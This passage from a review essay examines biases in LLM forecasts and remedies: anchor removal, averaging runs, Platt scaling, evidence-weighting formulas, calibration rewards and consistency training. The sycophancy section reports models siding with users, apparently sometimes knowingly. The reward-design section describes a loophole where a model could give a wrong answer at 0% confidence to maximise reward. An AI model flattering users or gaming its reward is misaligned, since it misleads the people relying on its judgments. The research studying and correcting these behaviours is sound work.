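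Another of his experiments was closer to Haran and colleagues' method because it used three options that covered every possibility. The average error was 8.7 points when models had to make the probabilities add up to 100%, and 7.4 points when they didn't have to and a program rescaled the numbers afterwards. The difference is small, and the models didn't become clearly better at picking the most likely option. But it suggests that the benefit of considering every possibility doesn't depend on the model making the probabilities add up itself. Models didn't have to divide a quantity into intervals in any of these tests, so we don't know from them whether the method would cure overprecision.

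Jhang also had models answer on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 to stop them from copying percentages in the question. The share of answers that repeated a number from the question fell from 31% to between 1% and 2%, but the average error rose by about 7 points. When Jhang converted the answers back to percentages, they were no less likely to match a number in the question, so the unusual scale had mostly kept the models from writing the same digits.

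### Why a remedy may not transfer

Asking one person for several estimates helps if the errors in those estimates are at least partly independent. If each of n estimates has an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Averaging five estimates therefore removes 80% of the variance if their errors are independent, but only 8% if the correlation is 0.9. When a language model writes five estimates in one answer, the earlier ones are part of the input for the later ones, so they can't be independent. If an anchor raises all five by ten points, the average will also be ten points too high. Separate runs at least prevent one estimate from influencing the next.

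An instruction to ignore a number has a different problem, because the number stays in the prompt. The model still processes it, so the instruction works only if training has taught the model to cancel the number's influence by the right amount. People have the same difficulty with a number they have already heard, but a program can remove a number from a prompt before the model reads it.

The interview also relies on a second person. An analyst who hears a suspiciously narrow range can ask what would have to happen for sales to fall outside it. With a prompt, either the questions are fixed in advance or the model has to notice its own errors. Human analysts still often collect judgments that contain the biases the analysis is meant to overcome, according to *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015). But an analyst who hasn't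 seen the sales plan can at least notice when the manager is anchored to it, while a model that checks its own answer is exposed to the same anchor in the prompt both times.

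## Can steps outside the model correct its forecasts?

Steps outside the model can correct some of its errors if each step suits the error. A program can delete an irrelevant number before the model reads the question, average several separate runs, or adjust the final probability by a formula. But averaging can't remove an error that every run shares, and a formula that corrects hedging makes an overconfident forecaster worse.

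### Removing the anchor

Leaving an irrelevant number out of the prompt is the surest way to stop it from affecting an estimate. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as the direct way to protect models that grade text, although they didn't test it. It is harder to say whether a model can tell what to leave out.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) studied this with race and gender instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each case had eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and a blinded version that mentioned neither. The blinded version shows what the model decides without that information, whereas nobody can observe what a human decision-maker who already has it would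 have decided without it.

The researchers measured answers in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A change of 1.34 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the blinded ones:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
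| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted copy added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, but every one moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Even a redacted copy of the case didn't help while the original was still in the conversation.

Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used this option in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. The models usually removed explicit mentions of race and gender from the question, but Qwen often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. The researchers therefore wrote the redacted questions themselves and showed each model its copy's answer to the redacted version. Both models usually adopted that answer.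 Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

A second experiment used 60 disputes between the user and another person. Both models tended to take the user's side, and telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person. When GPT-4.1 saw the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's, it followed verdicts for the user 83% of the time and verdicts against the user 76% of the time. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But the model making the final decision still knew which side the user was on, so a bias it was unaware of could have produced the same gap. A program can avoid this problem by using the copy's verdict directly.

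Neither experiment involved numerical anchors, but a model can't respond to a number it never receives.

### Forecasting before seeing the price

The model can forecast without seeing the market price, and a program can then average that forecast with the price, using weights fitted to past results. This uses the information in the price without letting it influence the model's forecast, and the model doesn't have to set the price's weight.

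Alur and colleagues tested a weighted average of the AIA Forecaster's forecasts and market prices on 1,610 questions from 322 markets. The forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126, the market 0.111, and the combination 0.106, better than either. The best weights were about a third for the forecaster and two thirds for the market, so a forecast of 40% and a price of 70% would give 60%. The interval for the forecaster's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, but it may be too narrow because each market supplied five questions with the same outcome.

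On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the combination (0.079) was slightly worse than the forecaster alone (0.075). However, 0.075 is also the score of the version that had the price in its prompt, while the version without it scored 0.085. The forecasts therefore probably already reflected most of what the price could add. Averaging the price with the forecasts made without it would directly test whether it is better to forecast before seeing the price.

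### Averaging separate runs

The AIA Forecaster starts with ten agents, each a separate run of the same model. Each agent searches the news, chooses its next query based on what it has found, and produces a forecast. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single agent scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. The median and an average without the highest and lowest forecasts did about equally well.

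These two scores show how much of the error was noise. If separate forecasts of the same question vary around their mean with variance σ², the average of n forecasts has an expected Brier score of C + σ²/n, where C is the expected score with infinitely many runs. Going from one run to ten removes 0.9σ², which is 0.0042 here, so σ² is about 0.0047 and a typical forecast was about seven percentage points from the mean for its question. C is then about 0.1135, and running more than ten agents could improve the score by at most another 0.0005.

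Separate runs can't influence each other, unlike several estimates within one answer. But everything the runs have in common remains in C, including the effect of any irrelevant number they all saw.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives an example of a shared oversight. Five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run noticed that the site used fixed map images that somebody would have to redraw, and forecast 28%. The other four missed this, and the average was 57%. The site didn't show the name in time. One question can't prove that 57% was wrong, but the average clearly gave little weight to the most useful observation.

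### Letting a model combine the forecasts

In principle, a model that read all the reasoning could notice such an observation and give it more weight. Alur and colleagues first asked a model to read the ten forecasts and produce a better one. It scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, and its reasoning showed that it focused too much on outliers. Suppose nine agents forecast 20% and one forecasts 70%, for an average of 25%. If the model answers 40% because of the outlier's argument when 25% is correct, the expected Brier score rises by 0.0225. Having the model pick the best of the ten forecasts was even worse, at 0.1191.

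In the final system, a supervisor does a narrower version of this job. It looks for points the agents disagree on, such as how often a similar event has happened, and searches for the facts that would settle them. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average. This method scored 0.1125.

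The supervisor's advantage over the average is small and may disappear after the system's last step, a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for the complete system and for the simple average after correction. Murphy tried a similar method, with a model that read all the reasoning and could search, but in preliminary tests it did worse than the average.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several of these steps in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using newer forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with news search for 1,587 ForecastBench questions. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 6.6%. Having a model reconcile the forecasts for groups of related questions made the score 4.0% worse.

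### Using the rules of probability

A program can also check forecasts against each other. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%. In OptimismBench, GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing it, which should have added up to 100%. The smallest adjustment that makes these two forecasts consistent adds four percentage points to each.

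Adjusting forecasts to make them consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest adjustment that makes these forecasts consistent sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it wrong.

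On their test questions, adjustments of this kind improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Yuan and colleagues did better with a small model that they trained to revise each forecast after reading the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them. It improved the score by 9.3% and removed most of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so the model seems to have benefited mainly from evidence the system found while researching related questions.

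### Recalibrating the final probability

If a forecaster's probabilities are consistently too close to 50%, or too far from it, a formula can move them. The usual one is Platt scaling:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here p is the original forecast and p′ the corrected one. With a = 0, the formula raises the odds to the power b. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1. With b = 1.73, the odds become 1.5^1.73 = 2.02 to 1, so the corrected forecast is about 67%. A forecast of 40% becomes 33%, and 50% stays the same. A value of b above 1 therefore extremizes forecasts, meaning it moves them away from 50%, and a value below 1 moves them toward 50%. The constant a corrects a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the probability of "yes". With a = −0.4 and b = 1, a forecast of 50% becomes 40%.

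Extremizing is often part of combining forecasts. One common method averages the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by a constant. Alur and colleagues show that this is the same as applying Platt scaling with a = 0 to the geometric mean of the odds.

The right value of b depends on the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives many events an 80% chance. With b = 1.73, this becomes 92%. The table shows how much each forecast adds to the expected Brier score, compared with forecasting the true frequency:

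| How often the events happen | Error added by 80% | Error added by 92% | Best value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.000 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.000 | 0.014 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.6 |

The correction nearly eliminates the overly cautious forecaster's error but makes the overconfident forecaster's error almost five times as large.

To find a and b, an analyst takes past forecasts with known outcomes and chooses the values that make those outcomes most probable. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses the same method to diagnose prediction markets. When a is close to zero, a fitted b above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. The fitted values may reflect chance features of the old questions, so the analyst has to test them on new ones.

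The AIA Forecaster's corrected score of 0.1076 used the fixed value of 1.73. Fitting the formula to the benchmark's own questions, and scoring each question with values fitted to the others, gave 0.1071. Fitting it to an older set of forecasting questions gave 0.1104, so the correction kept a little over half of its benefit when fitted to different questions.

In Yuan and colleagues' test on GPT-5.1, the same rule made the Brier score 1.7% worse. GPT-5.1 may have been overconfident, or it may have hedged so slightly that a value of 1.73 was too strong. The results may also differ because Alur and colleagues corrected an average of ten forecasts, which can be more cautious than the individual forecasts, while Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts. Murphy fitted the formula instead of using a fixed value and found no clear overall improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though preliminary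 results showed small gains for Kimi K2.5.

### A calibrator that reads the question

Platt scaling applies the same correction to every 60% forecast, whether the question concerns an election or a share price. When b is above zero, it also leaves the forecaster's ranking of events by likelihood unchanged. In May 2026, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* introduced a more flexible alternative, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a small language model with a billion parameters that takes the question and another model's forecast as input.

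The calibrator outputs a distribution over probabilities for the event. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread measures the uncertainty in that forecast. A mean of 60% could come from a distribution concentrated between 55% and 65%, or from one spread between 30% and 90%. Training on outcomes alone can't distinguish these cases, because each event happens or doesn't happen only once. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and the movement of prices on Polymarket.

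They trained it on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved from August 2025 onward. They then tested it on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a platform that had supplied none of the training questions. These are the results for forecasts from the open model Qwen3-32B, with lower numbers better throughout:

| Correction | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | Calibration error, Metaculus and Polymarket | Brier score, Kalshi | Calibration error, Kalshi |
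|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling improved forecasts on questions from the platforms it was fitted to but worsened them on Kalshi questions, while the calibrator improved both. This version of Platt scaling used the probability itself instead of its log-odds, so the results may not apply exactly to the formula above.

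Much of the improvement on Metaculus and Polymarket could have come from learning that most events in such questions don't happen. About 83% of the questions resolved "no", so giving every event a 17% chance would have scored 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141. The uncorrected forecasts did worse than that, Platt scaling about equalled it, and the calibrator did slightly better. If events happen more often on Kalshi, that would also explain why Platt scaling failed there.

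Forecasts to which the calibrator gave a wider spread had larger errors, whereas the original models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their errors. A user could therefore use the spread to decide which forecasts to check, even among those that give the same probability.

### Letting a formula weigh the evidence

All these corrections start from a probability that the model produced after reading everything at once. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the final probability outside the model. The model rates how strongly each piece of evidence supports each possible answer, using a separate call for each piece so that it doesn't see the others. A fixed table converts the ratings into numbers, and Bayes' rule combines them with a starting probability, which comes from historical data where possible.

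Suppose an event has a starting probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25 to 1. One article is three times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't, a second is twice as likely, and a third is half as likely. The final odds are 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75 to 1, or 43%. Without the first article, they would be 0.25 to 1, or 20%, so that article contributed 23 points. A user can check the contribution of every piece of evidence this way, which isn't possible with a model's written explanation.

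The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If a second website had copied the first article and the formula counted both, the result would be 69%. LEAP therefore groups evidence that shares a source and keeps one item from each group.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt that gave the same model the same evidence. LEAP picked the right answer more often for all five models tested, but its Brier score was better for only three. The score improved from 0.297 to 0.192 for Grok 4.20 Fast but worsened from 0.231 to 0.237 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The benchmark mixed forecasts with research questions whose answers were already on the web, so these results don't measure forecasting alone.

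On a smaller set of questions, LEAP had an expected calibration error of 0.088 and a Brier score of 0.206, compared with 0.184 and 0.269 for the single prompt. Part of this advantage came from the starting probability and from using about twice as much text. When the researchers also gave the single prompt the starting probability and averaged two of its answers, its Brier score fell to 0.250, which accounts for about 30% of LEAP's improvement. The rest seems to come from separating the evidence. Without the starting probability, however, LEAP's Brier score was 0.281, worse than the single prompt's. Removing the check for shared sources raised LEAP's calibration error to 0.158.

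LEAP limits the effect of an irrelevant number, which can distort the rating of the article it appears in but not the reading of the others. Chen and colleagues didn't test LEAP with planted anchors.

Murphy tested a similar division of labour and got the opposite result. In his main system, a model searches step by step, revising a written summary and a probability as it goes. He compared this with a formula, using the same search results for 80 questions. For the formula, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it weren't. The model's own revisions had a Brier score of about 0.088, compared with 0.117 for the best version of the formula and 0.136 for the starting probabilities alone. The formula did worse even though Murphy had chosen its strength on the same 80 questions, which gave it an advantage.

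LEAP compares the formula with a model that reads all the evidence in one prompt, while Murphy compares it with one that updates its forecast after every search and may be harder to beat. Murphy's formula also worked better when the model rating new results had a summary of the earlier ones. A report that repeats known facts should count for less than one that adds something, and a model can't distinguish the two if it reads each report in isolation. LEAP's check for shared sources catches copied articles, but it can miss two independent reports of the same fact.

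## Can training remove these biases?

Training can remove much of a model's overconfidence if it rewards well-calibrated probabilities as well as right answers. It can also teach a model to resist a particular kind of misleading hint, though the model may then ignore good hints too. No study appears to have trained a model to ignore irrelevant anchors, or to give the same advice whether the options are described as gains or losses.

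### What ordinary training rewards

Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and it becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. For questions with known answers, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has narrowed a question down to five equally likely answers, guessing scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so it can claim to be 99% sure without being penalized when it is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring is why models keep guessing when they are unsure. They want existing benchmarks to score uncertain answers differently, because adding new tests for invented facts would leave the main leaderboards unchanged.

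Chat training can reward overconfidence. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions to score the chat model's answers during training. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. It can learn people's other errors in the same way. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives the example of doctors, who are themselves prone to anchoring, and proposes changing the training objective to reduce the influence of such errors.

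*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites findings by Leng and others that even well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured higher calibration error in instruction-tuned models.

### A reward for honest probabilities

The alternative is to make the reward depend on the stated probability. Suppose an event has probability q and the model states p. Under the negative Brier score, the reward is −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't, so the expected reward is

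−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the average reward is highest when the stated probability, p, equals the true probability, q. If q is 70%, the average reward is −0.21 for stating 70%, −0.25 for stating 90% and −0.30 for stating 100%. Training a model this way doesn't require knowing q, because the reward is calculated from only p and the outcome.

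This reward has a loophole if the model also chooses the answer. It could give an obviously wrong answer, state 0% confidence, and earn the maximum reward of zero. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding one point for a right answer. If an answer has a chance s of being right and the model states s as its confidence, the expected reward is s − s(1 − s) = s². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

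The same bonus wouldn't be enough with a logarithmic score, because a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would still score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they left out one or both paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For comparison, they trained another copy with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and a separate classifier to predict whether that copy's answers were right. They then tested all three on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

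| Model | Correct, training task | Calibration error, training task | Correct, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, confidence from classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model's calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers (0.37 on the training task and 0.46 on the others), as it would if the model claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. Its calibration error on the training task fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because it got more answers right.

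RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task with almost no loss of accuracy. About half of the improvement in calibration seems to have carried over to new subjects, where confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 percentage points. When the model gave several contradictory answers to the same question in these subjects, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. Results were similar after training on 15,000 maths problems, with a calibration error of 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for the right-or-wrong reward.

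The reward reduced calibration error much more than instructions did. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its error on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without this analysis. But the classifier did almost as well as RLCR, so a developer who can run a second model may not need to retrain the first.

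### Training on real outcomes

The questions in that experiment already had answers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on forecasts, with the negative Brier score as the reward. They started with 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 program-generated ones. Each prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date. The model saw the questions in date order, and only once each so that it couldn't memorise the outcomes. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

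| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Combining seven runs may account for some of the improvement, but training probably accounts for most of it, since the trained model scored 0.199 before the researchers combined runs or added the generated questions. The model beat o1, a much larger reasoning model that is now old, but remained far behind the market.

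### Which scoring rule works best?

Many scoring rules reward honesty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them by training gpt-oss-120b separately with each on the same 7,076 questions about news events. The rules differ in which errors they penalise most. When an event happens, the logarithmic rule penalises a forecast of 1% twice as much as a forecast of 10% (4.6 against 2.3), while the Brier rule penalises it only about a fifth more (0.98 against 0.81). One rule from the beta family concentrates its penalties at low probabilities, and another does so near 50%.

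These are the results on 965 other questions. The last column shows how often the model gave the higher probability to the event that happened, in random pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't:

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
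| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

All five rewards improved the forecasts, and the first four gave similar Brier scores. The small differences in overall performance between the logarithmic and Brier rewards varied across repeated training runs. The rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% did worst, possibly because only 28.5% of the events happened and this rule gives little reward for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% one.

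Calibration improved much more than ranking did. Only 27% of the training events happened, and the trained models gave more low forecasts than before, so they may largely have learned that most events in such questions don't happen. A formula fitted to past forecasts could make the same correction without retraining. The study compared the trained models with the original model, but not with a version corrected this way.

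The training algorithm also matters. The model answered each question eight times, and the credit for each forecast was its reward minus the average of the eight rewards. The standard algorithm then divides this difference by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Turtel and colleagues left out this step because it changes how much each error counts.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The forecast of 100% scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 lower, as it should. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores makes the small gain and the large loss the same size, so the forecast of 100% gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the other time. Its average is then +0.8, so training pushes the model toward certainty.

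When the 2025 experiment used the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were that extreme, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or became gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text.

Neither forecasting experiment shows whether the gains carry over to new subjects, because the test questions came from the same kinds of sources as the training questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under changed conditions among the problems for future work.

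### Would this training remove anchoring?

A reward for honest probabilities also penalises anchoring, since an anchor that moves a forecast 10 percentage points away from the right probability lowers the reward by 0.01 on average. But the model can learn from this penalty only if its training prompts contain misleading numbers, and none of the three experiments added any.

Even with such prompts, the model would need many examples. Suppose it gives forecasts of 30% and 40% for the same question, and 30% is correct. The 30% forecast scores 0.07 higher if the event doesn't happen and 0.13 lower if it does. Its average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, but the standard deviation from one question to the next is about 0.09. It would take over 300 questions to distinguish the advantage clearly from chance.

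The prompts in the 2026 comparison did contain one arbitrary number, a sample answer of 0.75, with a note that it only illustrated the format. If this number raised the original model's forecasts, training may have corrected for it, which could explain part of the shift toward lower forecasts. But the sample answer was the same in every prompt, so the model could have learned to lower its forecasts without learning to ignore irrelevant numbers.

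Improving calibration by reducing a model's overconfidence could make anchoring worse. Owusu and Feldman found that the more certain a model was, the less an anchor moved its probabilities. Nobody seems to have tested whether calibration training has this effect.

The closest work on anchoring comes from finance. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-32B not to overreact to recent values. In one experiment, the model read 40 values from a computer-generated series and predicted the next ones. Each value's deviation from the long-run average was a fixed fraction of the previous value's deviation, plus random noise. When that fraction is zero, the latest value does not help predict the next one, much like an irrelevant anchor.

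Before training, the model overreacted to new values in every kind of series, most strongly when the fraction was zero. In those series, each extra point of upward revision overshot by about 0.46 points on average. The researchers then trained the model on about 30,000 examples that included the best possible forecast. On new series of the same kind, the overshoot fell to 0.07 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

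The second experiment used monthly returns on large US shares. Before training, a return 10 points higher in one month raised the model's forecast for the next month by 3.9 points. Training on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 reversed the effect, so that the same difference lowered forecasts for 2016 to 2024 by 1.2 points. This change doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate. The test prompts in both experiments also resembled the training prompts, so we can't tell whether training would reduce bias in other kinds of questions.

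Ordinary training in reasoning may not help either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested six biases and found that the reasoning version of a model family was never less biased than the non-reasoning version. In the SynAnchors results, however, reasoning models seemed less susceptible to anchoring.

### Training models to resist a hint

Another approach, consistency training, teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a misleading cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) collected GPT-3.5's own answers and reasoning on ordinary questions. They then added a sentence to each question in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to give its original response anyway. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

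Before training, the model chose a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when a user suggested it. Training reduced that increase to 3 points. On eight kinds of bias left out of training, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27. Extra training on the model's own answers without any cues lowered the average from 43 to 38, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on including cues in training.

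The effect of training varied widely between biases. When asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned 17% of its right answers, down from 50% before training. But when it had to choose the better of two texts, swapping their order still changed its choice 49% of the time, compared with 51% before. Chua and colleagues suggest that this order bias is harder to correct because the prompt contains no misleading text that the model could learn to ignore. None of the nine biases involved a numerical anchor.

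These tests used only wrong suggestions, so a model could have scored very well by ignoring every user suggestion. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct suggestions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They compared four versions of consistency training on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each version trains the model to keep one thing the same with or without a suggestion in the prompt: its words, its internal activations, its attention patterns, or how often it gives the suggested answer.

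All four versions made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much. On questions the models got wrong by themselves, they had originally followed more than half of the suggestions, whether right or wrong. After training, they followed far fewer of either kind. This is largely because ignoring the suggestion is the easiest way for a model to satisfy the training objective. The suggestions in the training questions were also wrong 80% of the time. Gupta and colleagues tried giving the original method training targets that took account of whether the suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the method's effect on both correct and wrong suggestions.

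Training a model to ignore suggested numbers has a drawback, because many suggestions are informative. After such training, Claude Haiku 4.5 might stop adopting an intern's price of $160, but it might also disregard a manager who knows the market.

The effect of the training also depended on where the cue appeared. In the training prompts, the cue always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its influence. Training with cues in several positions made the original method work on cues at the end of the prompt too, but for Llama it halved the effect on cues at the beginning. The training reduced the influence of other kinds of cue less than that of the trained kind, and for Llama the original method had almost no effect on them.

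Consistency training seems to weaken the cue's path through the network without removing it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) had traced several kinds of cue to a small set of attention components that already exist before post-training. When Gupta and colleagues reset these components to the values they have without the cue, 60% to 91% of the remaining errors disappeared. Further training on harmless instructions made the models follow cues more often again, though it had the same effect on models that never had consistency training.

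### Cues that are right half the time

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on two-option questions. Each prompt included a claim about what most people believe, such as "90% of people choose X", which was right exactly half the time. Training rewarded the model for a right answer, gave it a bonus for resisting a wrong claim, and penalized it for following one. Since the claims carried no information, ignoring them was the best policy.

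Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 70.1% to 83.3% on test questions that included a wrong claim. Accuracy also rose from 83.8% to 91.9% with a correct claim, so resisting wrong claims didn't make the model reject correct ones. Without any claim, it rose from 77.0% to 84.4%. A version trained only on wrong claims changed its answer much more often in response to correct ones, apparently because it had learned to treat every claim as unreliable.

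Because accuracy rose overall, the gap between accuracy with a helpful cue and accuracy with a harmful one is a better measure of each cue's influence. We can calculate it from the published results:

| Cue | Gap before training (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (used in training) | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Expert opinion | 9.4 | 12.3 |
| Distracting text | 32.9 | −7.5 |
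| Position of the right answer | 45.5 | 49.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the resistance carried over to expert opinions and distracting text, but not to position. But on these questions, expert opinions influenced the model at least as much after training as before. The large improvement for distracting text also looks doubtful. The original model's four published results for distracting text are almost identical on the validation and test sets, even though the two sets cover different subjects, so someone may have copied them by mistake. On two other sets of questions, training raised accuracy with misleading distractions by only 1.5 and 4.0 points. It raised accuracy with wrong expert opinions by 9.0 and 16.5 points, which is better evidence that some resistance carries over. Wang and colleagues didn't test anchoring or framing.

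### Framing

The closest work on framing tries to correct the model without retraining it. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. They reworded each scenario or its options to emphasise certain values, short-term or long-term effects, or vivid details. Their method, VALIGN, instructs the model to set aside how the scenario is presented and rely on its core values. As the model reads, VALIGN also moves its activations toward a direction associated with its stated values and removes the directions most sensitive to time and vividness.

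| Model | Decisions changed by rewording | With VALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 21.1% |

Some of these changes weren't caused by framing, since plain paraphrases changed 18% to 23% of Llama's decisions, slightly more than vivid wording did. The reworded versions also aren't always equivalent. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a model could reasonably treat the two differently.

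Telling the models to be objective raised the rate of changed decisions above 50% for each of the three. Random choices between two options would change about half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general rather than made them more sensitive to framing.

Consistency training could be adapted to gain and loss wording, but it would need a suitable target. When a prompt suggests an answer, the target is the model's response without the suggestion, but a choice worded as a gain or a loss has no obvious unframed version. Researchers might be able to use the prompts in which Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities, training a model to give the same advice after either wording alone as it gives after both.

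### Training a whole procedure

No study appears to have trained a full decision-analysis procedure into a model and then tested it for anchoring, overconfidence and framing. In the closest study, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three possible answers and give a probability for each, a step that resembles part of an analyst's interview. The reward counted the right answers and subtracted the average squared error of the probabilities.

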